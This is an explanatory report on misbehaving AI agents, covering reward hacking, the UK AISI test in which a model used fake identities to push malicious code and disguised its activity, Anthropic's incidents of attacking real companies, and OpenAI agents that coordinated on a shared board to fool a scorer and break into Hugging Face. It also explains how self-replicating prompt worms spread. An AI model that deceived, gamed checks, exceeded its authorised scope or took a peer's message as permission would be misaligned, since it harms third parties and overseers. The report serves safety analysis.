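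Whether a trait spreads during training probably also depends on how varied the training is. For a fixed amount of computing power, more variety should favour strategies that work in many environments.

If a developer divides 1,000 training updates evenly among ten environments, a trick that works in only one of them can earn reward in 100 updates. With 100 environments, that trick can earn reward in only ten updates, while a strategy that works everywhere can still earn reward in all 1,000. Developers want variety partly because it favours useful general skills. But variety also favours the habit of working out what the grader will reward, so adding more kinds of tasks won't necessarily remove that habit.

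An agent that trains on its own past work could learn the shortcuts it took in this way. None of these experiments tested that directly, but Shao and colleagues' self-training results make it a reasonable concern. A learned shortcut would also be harder to remove than a false note, because weights contain no single entry to find and delete.

### How much do deployed agents learn?

As of late 2026, deployed agents store most of what they learn after release as text. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini can remember things about their users between conversations. OpenClaw keeps a memory and loads skills. Hermes, an agent from Nous Research, also reviews its own work in the background to write new skills. Of the agents tested in the study by Mao and colleagues, only Hermes had its own skill-learning method. For the others, the researchers used methods from separate research projects.

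Changes to weights usually come from the developer, who trains a new version and can test it before release. The agents that trained themselves in Shao and colleagues' experiments were research systems. Claims that today's products continuously improve themselves therefore mostly refer to changes in their notes and procedures.

When an office assistant stores what it learns in notes and skills rather than in the model's weights, the changes are easier to inspect. The firm can read the notes, compare them with last month's copy and delete the bad ones. But a stranger's email can also change them, while it can't alter the weights. And when the vendor replaces the model, the assistant keeps its old notes and skills, so the firm ends up with a combination the vendor has never tested.

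## Can an agent do serious harm when nobody attacks it?

An agent can do serious harm with no attacker involved. In July 2026, Anthropic disclosed that its model Claude Opus 4.7 had attacked a real company during a security exercise that was supposed to involve only a fictional one. The model downloaded user data in bulk and deleted records. Nobody had planted instructions for it to read or asked it to attack a real business. Several similar cases became public that summer. Researchers still disagree about whether to blame the models, the people who designed the tests, or a false belief that the targets weren't real.

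### Error, reward hacking and overreach

Emergent harmful behaviour can look like an ordinary mistake. Suppose the office assistant is following the manager's earlier order to clear every overdue invoice by Friday, and large payments need the manager's approval. If the assistant misreads a £150 bill as £1,500 and overpays, that is a plain error. If it changes the due dates so that no invoice counts as overdue, that is reward hacking, because the list is clear but the suppliers are still unpaid. If it finds the manager's password in an old email and uses it to approve a large payment, that is overreach. The last two actions are also emergent harmful behaviour if they do damage, since nobody asked for them.

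*Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, a primer from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes ordinary errors as failures of reliability. Such errors can do serious harm, but they aren't deliberate attempts to get round oversight. METR (2026), a research organisation that tests AI models, measures overreach by how far an agent "knowingly" went beyond what its user intended.

It is hard to establish what information a model has, but a practical test is to give the agent the correct facts and see whether its behaviour changes. An assistant that had misread the bill would then pay the right amount. Repeating the facts might make no difference to an assistant that used the manager's password, because it already had them. Researchers applied much the same test to the incidents of 2026.

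### Staged scenarios

In 2025, the best-known evidence of harm without an attacker came from *Agentic Misalignment*, an Anthropic experiment. The researchers gave 16 models from several developers access to email at fictional companies. In one scenario, the agent read that an executive planned to replace it and was having an affair. Many of the models threatened to reveal the affair unless the executive cancelled the replacement.

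The researchers wrote the scenario so that the agent had few other ways to avoid replacement, and they put blackmail material in its inbox. The experiment showed that models could blackmail someone, but it provided little evidence of how often they would do so in an ordinary office. A model may also treat a contrived scenario as fiction and continue the story.

Harmful behaviour that nobody tried to provoke is stronger evidence than harmful behaviour in a staged test, because no test designer chose the temptation. But such an incident usually happens only once, in uncontrolled conditions, so its cause is hard to identify. The most informative studies replay a real incident, changing one thing at a time.

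### The UK incident of July 2026

The UK AI Security Institute tests how well new models can hack, in case people misuse them for attacks. In July 2026 it gave agents a capture-the-flag exercise, in which an agent must break into a simulated network and retrieve a protected piece of data. The institute's *Incident Report* covers 122 runs with seven models. In ten of those runs, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet against real people and organisations. Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run.

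Mythos 5 went out of bounds in nine of its 43 runs, or about one in five. That isn't a reliable estimate of how often it would do so again, because the runs were not independent. Some agents found and used accounts that an earlier agent had left behind. GPT-5.6 Sol had 35 runs, and the other five models had only 44 between them. None of those five went out of bounds, but they had too few runs to conclude much from that.

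In the most serious case, a Mythos 5 agent tried to get malicious code into a real open-source project. It researched the project's maintainers, created several fake identities and used them to press one maintainer to accept the code. When someone publicly challenged the code, the agent edited its earlier activity to look harmless and considered returning under a new identity. It also sent messages and files to real people to try to get them or their AI coding tools to run hostile code.

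The maintainer refused the code. A member of the public found it suspicious and opened it only in an isolated environment. The institute found no evidence of real-world harm, but said that in several cases the attempt had nearly succeeded and failed only because people were vigilant.

Several causes lay in the test itself. The institute had given the agents internet access so that they could download tools, and had switched off the developers' filters against hacking. The instructions did not forbid using the internet against outsiders or deceiving people. In some runs, a mistake in the prompt led the agent to conclude that the task had no permitted solution. But some agents broke the limits even when they had what they needed to solve the task as intended.

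Anthropic became more critical of the model in public over the following months. In August, its statement was about the need to discuss how to evaluate capable agents safely, according to Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026). In October, it published *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). Bot Mutiny's *Claude Mythos 5 Fake Identities in UK AISI Test* (2026) quotes Anthropic as calling the use of fake identities "a severe form of dishonesty".

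### Would the facts have stopped it?

UK AISI's own follow-up examined alignment, which its *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026) defines as whether a model reliably acts as intended, including by staying within the limits it has been given. During the incident, Mythos 5 had called the people it was targeting "personas", as if they were characters in the exercise. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) tested whether better information would have stopped the attack.

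A long task eventually produces more text than a model can read at once, so the harness replaces the older text with a summary. The researchers took the summary from just before Mythos 5 submitted its malicious code and added as many as 16 clarifications. These suggested or stated that the maintainer was a real person unrelated to the exercise and that the agent was on the real internet. The researchers then let the model continue for up to 50 turns, while a simulator with no internet access supplied the results of its tool calls. In separate trials, they stopped the task and asked the model whether continuing would harm a real person.

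With about four clarifications, Mythos 5 answered more often than not that the attack was harmful and out of scope. But when it resumed the task instead, it continued the attack in every run, even with all 16 clarifications, which would have corrected a plain error. When the researchers also added an explicit instruction not to attack, it usually complied but still attacked in three of 25 runs.

"Continued the attack" here includes preparing for an attack as well as carrying one out. Like Mythos 5, two OpenAI models (GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol) and three other Claude models (Mythos 5.1, Opus 5 and Opus 4.8) often attacked in situations where they said, when asked, that attacking would harm real people. Only Opus 5.5 never attacked. The gap between answers and actions depends partly on the question. When the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real, the gap was clear in Mythos 5,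 Opus 4.8 and Opus 5 but slight or absent in the others.

Järviniemi and colleagues suspect that alignment training carries over better to direct questions than to long, difficult tasks. This would fit Anthropic's earlier finding that safety training on chat-like conversations left much of a model's misalignment in place during agent tasks.

The researchers also describe Mythos 5's thinking as "motivated reasoning", meaning that it reached conclusions that let it continue. When they asked whether the maintainer was real, Mythos 5 often argued that the project was bait because it contained an instruction file for an AI coding assistant, even though many human programmers now use such assistants. It sometimes cited the date, 2026, as a sign that the environment was artificial, although Anthropic had released the model that June. The researchers listed 15 kinds of invalid argument, all supporting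 the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated.

That one-sidedness is weaker evidence of bias because the maintainer was in fact a real person. A model arguing otherwise had to use bad arguments, while a model that gave the right answer could use good ones. Stronger evidence is that Mythos 5 made invalid arguments more often than less capable Anthropic models, since a lack of ability can't explain that.

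### One hundred other scenarios

Järviniemi and colleagues also ran eight models through 100 simulated hacking exercises to find out whether the incident was a fluke. Each exercise began with a summary of earlier failed attempts and a clear statement of the permitted target. The table shows how often each model tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider, and the main reason found in its chain of thought when it did not.

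| Model | Tried to deliver malicious code | Main reason for stopping short |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 5 | 1% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0% | Out of scope or harmful |
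| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical obstacles |

GPT-5.5's zero is less reassuring than Opus 5.5's because GPT-5.5 stopped at practical obstacles and might go further if they were smaller. The figure for Opus 4.8 may be too low, since it ran out of space for text before the end of 153 of its 200 runs. GPT-6 Astra's result is hard to interpret because in 89% of its runs it correctly stated that its tool results were fabricated. It might act differently on the real internet, but it still broke the limits of its task.

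The newer Claude models did far better than Mythos 5, but they also recognised much more often that they might be in a test of alignment. Mythos 5 raised that possibility in its reasoning in only 2% of its runs. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), the institute and Anthropic disagree about the reason for the improvement, which could be better training or the newer models' tendency to behave well when they suspect a test. The institute says its results can't separate the two explanations. That is the safer position for now, so a firm shouldn't assume that a newer model would behave as well when it thinks the work is real.

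### Anthropic's four incidents

In September 2026, Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in its own hacking tests. The same outside partner had built the exercises used in all four. The prompts stated that the model had no internet access, but a configuration error had left the connection open. As in the UK test, Anthropic had switched off the usual safeguards against hacking. None of the prompts specified which systems were in scope.

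| Model | What it did | How it treated the targets |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | Published a malicious package in PyPI, the public store of Python software, and used credentials from a system that installed it to enter a security vendor's live database | Called the internet a simulation |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Attacked a company that shared its fictional target's name, copied user data and deleted records | Recognised the company as real but assumed it was in scope |
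| Internal research model | Broke into neighbouring systems after its assigned target shut down | Took them for other contestants' targets, then stopped when it recognised a real company |
| Early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | Broke into third parties' systems after it was unable to abort its task | Not yet studied in the same depth |

Fifteen systems installed Mythos 5's package. Anthropic believes all of them belonged to security vendors who install new packages in sandboxes to check them. PyPI removed the package within an hour. The model's persistence is more worrying than the damage. To get a PyPI account, it tried many email providers and looked for cryptocurrency to pay for a phone number.

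When Anthropic disclosed the first three incidents on 30 July, it described them as closer to operational failures. It said Claude had attacked real systems because it believed they were part of the exercise. The evidence was mainly Claude's chain of thought, in which it repeatedly called the internet a simulation. By September, Anthropic thought it had been wrong to infer Claude's beliefs so confidently from Claude's statements alone. It now attributed the conduct to biased reasoning, in which the model interprets evidence in ways that justify what it is doing, and to recklessness, a tendency to keep trying to solve the task even when this could cause harm.

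The main evidence for biased reasoning is that Mythos 5 recognised the real internet far more often outside the task than during it. Anthropic showed fresh copies of the model each tool result from the incident on its own and asked whether it came from a real system. The copies judged 79% of the results to be signs of a real system. During the incident, the model clearly labelled new evidence as real in only about 1% of its steps. The two figures aren't perfectly comparable, because the copies had to answer the question, while the model in the incident could ignore it, as it did in 27% of its steps. But in another 72%, it attributed the evidence to the simulation.

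Anthropic also asked Mythos 5 at many points in the transcript whether its actions might affect real systems. Soon after it committed to the malicious package, up to 88% of its answers acknowledged that they might. By the time it published the package, almost none did. That share should have risen, because the model had since received more evidence that it was on the real internet.

Anthropic studied recklessness by resampling, which means restarting a model from a chosen point in a transcript, with some of the text changed, to see whether it acts differently. Mythos 5 was restarted at the point where it was about to commit to the package. When the text included signs of a real system, the model noted that the target might be real in about 88% of runs, up from about 11%. It took the harmful step in about 45% of runs either way.

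Telling the model bluntly, in one line of a tool result, that the target was a live machine on the public internet worked better. The model then never uploaded the package by its original route, although in 22% of runs it looked for a simulated way to do so. Anthropic also tried reminding the model that only the systems named in its task were in scope. Mythos 5 stopped 90% of the time when the reminder came immediately before the next step, but only 40% of the time when it came three turns earlier.

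This may explain why one line stopped the original attack in Anthropic's experiment while 16 clarifications failed in the institute's. Anthropic placed its line in the latest tool result, while the institute's clarifications were in a long summary of earlier work. The institute also watched for longer and counted preparation as attacking. The difference in placement suggests that a rule against paying disputed invoices may have less effect if the office assistant reads it on Monday morning and reaches the invoice on Friday.

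Opus 4.7 responded much more to information, and went ahead with the attack significantly less often when Anthropic added clues that nobody had authorised it. Its conduct was reckless, but closer to a mistake about what the task allowed.

The internal research model had decided to stop, but when Anthropic replayed the moment at which it had recognised a real company, it backed off in only 5.5% of runs. The original exercise gave it no permitted way to abandon the task. When instructions allowed it to report a broken environment without penalty, it gave up every time within four turns of discovering that its target was gone.

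Anthropic then built simulated versions of the incidents, including an exercise whose only solution was out of bounds. In that exercise, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for the newer Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. The newer models did so only after correctly stating that their environment was simulated. Their rates are far higher than the 1% and 0.3% in the institute's 100 scenarios, so the rate depends on both the exercise and the definition of harm.

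### How common is this?

METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* lists 44 cases in which agents took steps clearly against their users' intentions. Twenty-five involved both overreach and deception, and in five the agent's actions could have fooled a user even on closer review. Secure AI Now's *Frontier AI models are already misbehaving*, which discusses METR's findings, describes an agent that had accidentally seen the correct answer to a problem and widened its margin of error so that its result would not look "implausibly tight".

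The catalogue can't show how often incidents occur, because it doesn't count tasks in which nothing went wrong. METR took 18 cases from its own capability tests, choosing the most interesting from a much larger number of cheating attempts. Another 24 came from public documents, and two came anonymously from companies. Anthropic's system cards supplied 21 of the 44 cases, which may reflect how much Anthropic publishes as much as how its models behave. METR also can't rule out that companies missed or withheld much worse incidents.

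METR's selection makes the catalogue more useful in one respect, because it leaves out tests designed to provoke misbehaviour and so avoids the main weakness of *Agentic Misalignment*. METR also believes that most of the cases from public documents happened during real use, so overreach is not confined to tests, although the attacks on outside companies and maintainers described above all happened during tests.

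Anthropic searched about 481 million transcripts from its tests, training and other internal work for further incidents, and found none as serious as the four it had already identified. This gives only a rough idea of how rare severe cases are, because in most of those transcripts the model had little opportunity to attack an outsider. In the UK test, where it had the opportunity, Mythos 5 attacked an outsider in nine of 43 runs. Milder cases may be much more common. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, relays a September report by Axios that OpenAI and Anthropic were examining tens of thousands of episodes.

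The institute's 100 scenarios do provide rates, but only for hacking exercises, so a firm whose agent does other work can't use them as forecasts. A buyer also can't judge a model by its developer, because Anthropic's models had both the highest rate and one of the two lowest.

An October post in Transluce's *Incident Investigations* describes MiniMax, GLM and Grok models trying to get past websites' registration and bot checks during benchmark runs, though it did not establish that any succeeded. Epoch AI's *AI agents attempted exploits on our website* reports that, in the same month, agents in another organisation's alignment test probed Epoch's site and impersonated its staff, but did not reach any private data.

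### Does training reward it?

Järviniemi and colleagues suggest that training may favour models that reason badly when doing so lets them finish the task. A model that decides an obstacle is fictional, ignores it and completes the exercise scores higher than one that stops. Over many rounds of training, models could learn to favour conclusions that let them continue.

Anthropic found examples of biased reasoning in its training data but no single root cause. The behaviour did not become more common as training went on, which is evidence that training did not directly reward it. Adding more alignment exercises reduced it. The institute has no access to that data, and Anthropic has an interest in the answer, so neither can settle the matter alone. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that METR wants outside experts to be able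 to run the models involved and analyse their training data. METR has begun such an investigation of Anthropic's incidents.

Models may also learn to seek reward itself, by working out what the grader will score highly. CSIS attributes some cheating on tests to reward signals that train a model to put winning ahead of the rules.

The Mythos 5 incidents neither confirm this explanation nor rule it out. In a capture-the-flag exercise, finding the flag both completes the task and earns the score, so an agent pursuing either would act the same way. The separate incident in which OpenAI's agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face fits reward-seeking better, because most of the attackers were looking for information about the scorer, according to Platformer.

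### Misaligned models, careless tests or a belief in fiction?

Ciaran Martin, the founding head of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, emphasises the testers' role. In Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again*, Martin says that the summer's incidents had different causes but one common failure, "that they weren't being monitored". Melanie Mitchell of the Santa Fe Institute also stresses human decisions: "You ask an AI system to hack, and it hacks."

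Good evidence supports this view. Anthropic thinks its incidents would not have happened if the test environments had been isolated as intended, and the UK institute accepts that its design choices partly enabled the behaviour. But careless design can't explain why models behaved so differently in the same conditions. In the institute's 100 scenarios, the share of runs in which the model tried to deliver malicious code ranged from 0% to 60% across models. A model's training affects how often it makes a bad decision, even though the design of the test determines whether that decision reaches a real person.

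Anthropic's original explanation, that the models thought the setting was fictional, has some support but doesn't fully account for the attacks. According to the prompts, the models had no internet access, and a hacking exercise is normally a simulation. In the UK incident, the summary Mythos 5 worked from also used words such as "persona" and "sim", so the agent kept receiving its own earlier mistake as background. However, Mythos 5 went on attacking even though Järviniemi and colleagues removed that wording before their experiments, and Opus 4.7 attacked a company it had correctly identified as real.

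Anthropic also looked for signs of unspoken doubt in Mythos 5's internal activity. In 19% of the steps where its text called the environment simulated, one tool for interpreting that activity produced a description of something real. These tools can produce made-up explanations, and Anthropic treats the result as inconclusive. It is still unknown whether Mythos 5 held a sincere but biased belief or wrote down a convenient one.

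Such a model would be unsafe to use even if its belief were sincere. If the office assistant decided that a supplier was fictional, the supplier would still lose its money. Järviniemi and colleagues cite an OpenAI measurement in which models referred to being in a simulation in 0.76% of internal deployment traffic.

The remaining explanation is misalignment, in the limited sense that the models did not reliably stay within the limits of their tasks. The best evidence for this is that the models' actions did not match their answers when asked, and that models from different developers behaved in similar ways. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the safety organisation Apollo Research, points out in Scientific American's report that the developers have "multibillion-dollar incentives" to prevent such conduct and still can't.

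An agent can do this kind of harm without having secret plans. In its four incidents, Anthropic found no goals beyond the assigned task and no attempts to evade oversight. The agent in the UK test did disguise its earlier activity, but in both groups of incidents the agents were trying to solve the exercises people had given them.

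## What happens when agents influence one another?

In July 2026, about 700 AI agents took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI was running the agents in separate sandboxes to test how well they could hack practice targets. Nobody had asked them to attack a real company or to work together, and no outsider had planted instructions for them. They found one another through shared infrastructure, and the messages they left there changed what other agents did.

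### A note in a package store

OpenAI trains and tests many of its agents without internet access. Their tasks often need extra software, so OpenAI let the agents' sandboxes fetch it from Artifactory, its internal package store. Many of the agents used the same login.

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) dates the first message to 12 May. During a training run, an agent could not reach a protein database file it needed, so it saved a note in the store asking others to upload it. The next day, other agents found such notes and began leaving their own. The shared login already let them write to the store, so they did not need to hack it.

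By 26 May, agents had reached the internet through a flaw in the store, partly by using information from the notes. A month later they gained administrator rights over the store, and on 4 July their heavy use made it stop working. OpenAI closed the routes it knew about and rebuilt the store, which also erased the messages. The people leading this response did not know about the message board, although another team had seen an agent using it in May.

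Testing resumed on 7 July with ExploitGym, a set of capture-the-flag exercises in which an agent must get the flag by exploiting a specified weakness in a program. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents. On 8 July, one of them concluded that its task was impossible and noticed that other agents were using the same store. It could create folders there, so it created one whose name was a request for help. Three hours later, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages.

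The agents soon worked out how to calculate the flag for any task, and could have submitted it for full marks. But they had read the ExploitGym paper, which describes a check on how an agent obtained its flag, and they wrongly assumed that OpenAI used this check. Much of what they did next was an attempt to fool it.

On 10 July, an agent found Hugging Face users' credentials exposed on the public internet and posted them to the board. The next morning the same agent made Hugging Face's servers return private files, and that afternoon another agent ran its own commands on the servers. According to OpenAI's technical report, agents later ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production workers, which process datasets, and downloaded four private code repositories. Most of the agents on the board stopped at the same moment early on 12 July, for unknown reasons. Hugging Face shut out the rest on 13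 July.

The earlier agents left keys and code in the store, which remained there after those agents were gone. On 19 July, agents running on a different OpenAI model found this material and used it to regain administrator access. The two groups of agents had never exchanged messages.

### How much is known?

Three investigators from METR and Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies how to control AI systems, spent six days at OpenAI. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that about 1,200 agents used the main board between 8 and 13 July and sent more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of the agents joined the attack. Roughly 95% of the agents involved ran on an unreleased research model that OpenAI had trained to persist and to work with other agents, and the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol.

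OpenAI set the dates and agreed a list of seven questions with the investigators. The questions did not cover how the behaviour arose in training, whether it was part of a wider pattern, or the later break-ins at OpenAI itself. The investigators could not run the main model. OpenAI could also redact non-public information, though METR says no redactions affected the conclusions except where the report notes it. Critics objected to the narrow scope, and some refused to call the investigation independent because OpenAI also decides who gets access after the next incident.

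The critics are right that the investigation was limited in scope. Greenblatt (2026), one of the investigators, notes in a short summary, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, that checking OpenAI's own report was outside their remit. We therefore rely almost entirely on OpenAI's account of the events of May and June and of everything about training.

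Within those limits, the message count is reliable. It comes from the store's records, and METR traced 93 of 100 randomly chosen messages to the exact step at which an agent wrote them. OpenAI also invited the investigators back twice and gave them much fuller data each time. The number of attackers and the findings about motives are less certain, because they depend on how GPT-5.6 Sol, which had taken part in the attack, classified the transcripts. The model did most of the analysis because there was far too much text for three people to read, and METR found that it often adopted the point of view of the agent it was reviewing.

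### Why did so many join?

METR looked at 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack began. About 20% were taking part when one agent confirmed that it could read files on Hugging Face's servers. The share then rose quickly to more than 90%.

To find out why, the investigators had GPT-5.6 Sol label the reasons in the chains of thought of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. An agent could have several reasons, and METR did not have time to check the labels carefully.

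| Reason for joining | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
| A solution to the task, or records of other agents' attempts | 89 |
| Shared infrastructure or credentials | 66 |
| Opportunistic exploration | 44 |
| An assignment from another agent | 25 |
| Resetting the target program | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

Only a quarter of the agents had an assignment from another agent. Nearly all expected the attack to help them get past the scorer, and posts on the board encouraged this. For example, the agent that started the board told a newcomer with the same task that the scorer was strict about how an agent got its flag. An agent that ignored every order from its peers could still have joined the attack because it believed what they said about the scorer. A filter that looks for injected instructions would probably miss this, since a false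 statement about a scorer isn't an instruction.

Agents corrected other errors that spread. One agent urged another to try something that might restart its sandbox. The volunteer never reported back, and other agents soon warned everyone not to repeat the experiment. The mistake about the scorer lasted much longer because an agent's run ended when it submitted an answer, so it couldn't tell the others what had happened.

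Orders did influence some of the work. One agent with a large budget sent about a tenth of all assignments on the board while it was active, and the agents that received them often passed parts on to others. Of 30 agents that METR picked at random, nine had received work that originated with this agent. An attacker who hijacked such a coordinator would reach many agents that had never read the attacker's text.

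Some agents put their own tasks at risk. In one project, coordinators recruited agents that were running out of budget and asked them to crash their own target programs, hoping a substitute would load instead. If it didn't, the recruit would almost certainly fail its task. One agent that promised to try this wrote, "Coordinator assumes sacrificial. We should obey collective." This is hard to explain if each agent cared only about its own score, although many of the recruits had little to lose because they had already seen their flag by cheating and believed the scorer would fail them anyway.

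### The four patterns

OpenAI attributes the incident to reward hacking, persistence on tasks that seemed impossible, unauthorised communication, and agents adopting goals from one another.

The reward hacking started well before July. In one training task, an agent had to recreate a piece of software without seeing the original. It broke into the place where the original was stored, copied it and received a high reward. OpenAI later reviewed the chain of thought from a training run that contributed to the research model. It found that as training went on, agents more often probed their surroundings in ways the task didn't allow. Because some of this probing earned reward, training reinforced it.

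OpenAI describes agents looking up solutions online as a main driver of the incident, while METR puts more weight on the scorer. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, quotes investigators who said the agents could already generate the answer to any task when they attacked. METR's account fits the sequence of events better, though both accounts describe agents trying to get a score they hadn't earned.

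More persistent agents were more likely to look for help. Of ExploitGym's 898 tasks, 198 (22%) had not been solved by any OpenAI model. Yet these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board, so an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to come up as a solved one. Agents that OpenAI allowed to reason for longer were also more likely to find the board and use it. Some of the unsolved tasks may be possible, but the ExploitGym paper estimates that 30–40% of the target programs can't be exploited in the intended way.

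OpenAI trains its models to divide up work and exchange messages through an official tool, and believes that the unauthorised communication grew out of this training. It often began when an agent left a file as a reminder to itself, and another agent found the file, inferred that other agents were present and wrote back. During the training run that OpenAI reviewed, the more serious kind of unauthorised communication, such as passing data to other agents, rose sharply, but a developer tracking only the overall rate would have missed this because that rate stayed roughly level.

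These trends suggest that training contributed, but they don't prove it. OpenAI has published charts for one run, which it made afterwards using monitors it had tuned to find this kind of behaviour. It has not reported training a similar model without the multi-agent tasks to see whether the message boards disappear. Anthropic found no rise during training in the biased reasoning behind its own incidents, so the cause may differ between developers.

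### "GO"

The fourth pattern is the most important for a threat model, and one episode in OpenAI's account shows it. An agent was about to run unauthorised code on Hugging Face's systems. It wrote in its chain of thought that it should not do "unauthorized real infrastructure harm" and that its task covered only the exercise. It paused, but another agent then wrote "GO" on the board and set a six-minute deadline. The first agent called this an authorisation and went ahead.

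The agent that wrote "GO" had no authority over Hugging Face's systems or over the first agent. Its message was just text in a shared store, and the first agent read it the way the office assistant reads an email. In the ranking that OpenAI taught GPT-5-Mini, text from tools comes last. An agent that applied this ranking would have given "GO" no more weight than a line on a web page.

This works like goal hijacking, but without an outside attacker. The second agent was probably not trying to subvert the first, since both were pursuing the same goal. Cisco distinguishes hijacking from drift by whether there was an identifiable instruction from outside. By that rule, the first agent was hijacked, because the instruction came from outside it, but the group as a whole drifted, because no instruction came from outside the group. An investigator who reads one transcript at a time will see only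 the hijacking.

The message also did less than a typical injection does. The agent already had the code and a reason to run it, and "GO" removed an objection but didn't give it a new goal. The agent might have run the code anyway after a few more steps. Replaying the moment without the message would help show whether it would have, but OpenAI doesn't let even its own researchers access the model.

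The agents had developed a small system of permissions by then. They used "HOLD" to ask others to wait and "VETO" to object, and an agent could announce a plan and proceed if nobody objected. One agent gave the others about 40 seconds to object. These conventions kept agents from spoiling each other's work, and sometimes worked well. But they also let an agent with doubts consult other agents instead of a human, and those agents usually supported continuing the attack. One agent acknowledged that the attack was outside its scope and then wrote: "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue."

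It is unclear why a peer's message carried so much weight. Training in teamwork is one likely reason. Another possible reason is similarity. Ye and colleagues found that models judge where text comes from largely by its style. Copies of the same model write alike, so a peer's message may resemble the reader's own reasoning more than a stranger's email does. METR noticed that agents often understood messages that seemed far too short to make sense. Nobody has yet shown that similarity makes a peer's messages more persuasive.

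### The agents that refused

Some agents read the board and left. One described the attack as "clearly unethical" and added, "We won't." Another worked out that a peer had uploaded malicious datasets and decided to stay away. OpenAI also reports that some agents took destructive action to stop others from moving private data.

One agent proposed on the board that they send a polite email to the owner of a private dataset, asking for access. The agent that had found the Hugging Face credentials vetoed this as social engineering, meaning the manipulation of people to get access, and the proposer dropped the plan. The agent that vetoed the email was willing to break into the company's servers, so its limits had little to do with how much harm each action would cause.

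METR concludes that ethical doubts very rarely changed what agents did. In about 1,300 transcripts, it found three to six agents that considered telling a human about the attack or the cheating, and none that tried. Some reasoned that reporting wasn't their task, and others saw no way to do it.

Even frequent refusals might not have prevented the attack. Suppose 50 agents each have one chance to take a harmful step, and each independently has a 90% chance of refusing. The chance that at least one goes ahead is 1 − 0.9^50, or about 99.5%. On a shared board, one is enough, because it can post the result for all the others. A refusal rate that would be reassuring for a single agent is therefore much less reassuring for a large group, unless the agents that refuse also raise the alarm.

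### Instructions that copy themselves

Before 2026, most research on harm spreading between agents assumed that an attacker started it. In 2024, Cohen and colleagues built Morris II, named after a 1988 computer worm, to show that a prompt could spread through email assistants by itself. As *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* explains, a hostile email contains text that gets the assistant to follow the email's instructions, a harmful task, and an instruction to include the whole text in the assistant's output. The assistant stores the email, retrieves it later while drafting a reply, and sends a copy to the next person. If that person also uses such an assistant, the cycle repeats.

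The researchers tested this in a closed system with 2,000 messages from 20 employees of Enron, the energy company whose mail became public after its collapse. In one configuration, about one in five generated messages compromised another assistant. Whether such a prompt dies out or spreads depends on how many new assistants each compromised one infects:

R = messages sent to new people × share of them with a vulnerable assistant × chance that a message works

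A self-replicating prompt spreads when R, the average number of assistants that each compromised assistant goes on to compromise, is above 1. If each message has a one-in-five chance of compromising a vulnerable assistant and every recipient has one, R exceeds 1 when each compromised assistant sends six messages. If only one recipient in ten has a vulnerable assistant, it takes more than 50. Firms that buy the same assistant therefore increase each other's risk. Morris II showed that such spread is possible, but there is no sign that it ever spread on public email.

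Similar attacks work inside a single system. *Prompt Injection 2.0* (2025) describes research by Lee and Tiwari on "prompt infection", in which a malicious instruction passes from one cooperating agent to the next. *Autonomous LLM Agent Worms* (2026) describes a worm that spreads between different agent products through the files they store, without any human action. Memory poisoning makes this worse because an agent that saves the instruction can pass it on weeks later.

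*AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms* (2026) describes a worm that runs its own language model and works out a new attack for each machine it reaches. Its victims don't need to use AI, so a defence that stops agents from obeying one another would not protect against it. In a contained test network, the worm exploited three weaknesses that became public only after the model's training had ended.

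*Agents of Chaos* studied agents in conditions closer to ordinary use. Its six agents ran on Kimi K2.5 or Claude Opus 4.6, shared chat channels with people and with each other, and could rewrite their own instructions. Unsafe practices and defamatory claims spread between agents, but agents also helped each other to be careful. In one case they coordinated over suspicious requests, and in another they recognised that an injection broadcast to them violated policy.

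Those agents rarely did much on their own initiative and tended to ask their owners for detailed instructions even when told to act independently. OpenAI's research model, which had been trained for persistence and given tasks it couldn't solve, behaved very differently. This suggests putting agents in contact isn't enough to produce something like the July attack, though two weeks with six agents can't rule out that it would be enough with 1,200.

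### Peers and shared services in the threat model

A threat model for several agents has to treat each agent's output as untrusted input to the others, even when the same firm runs them all on the same model. Suppose the firm in the earlier examples adds a second assistant, so that one reads the mail and the other makes payments. A thief emails new bank details for a supplier. The first assistant summarises the email as "supplier has confirmed new account" and passes this on. Splitting the work keeps the thief's wording away from the payments assistant, but the thief's claim still gets through, and it now looks more reliable because it comes from a trusted assistant.

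The model should therefore record where a claim first came from, as well as which agent passed it on. As with Alibaba Cloud's request, checking the sender's identity isn't enough. One of OpenAI's agents accidentally posted under another's name and set off an action nobody wanted. Some agents then began to sign their messages cryptographically, and at least 19 published keys for this. But a valid signature on "GO" would have proved only which agent wrote it.

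It helps if agents can accept information from their peers but not permission. The payments assistant can treat a peer's note as a reason to look up the supplier's details, but only a named person can approve the change. OpenAI's first agent did not make this distinction when it accepted a peer's permission to do something its own instructions did not allow.

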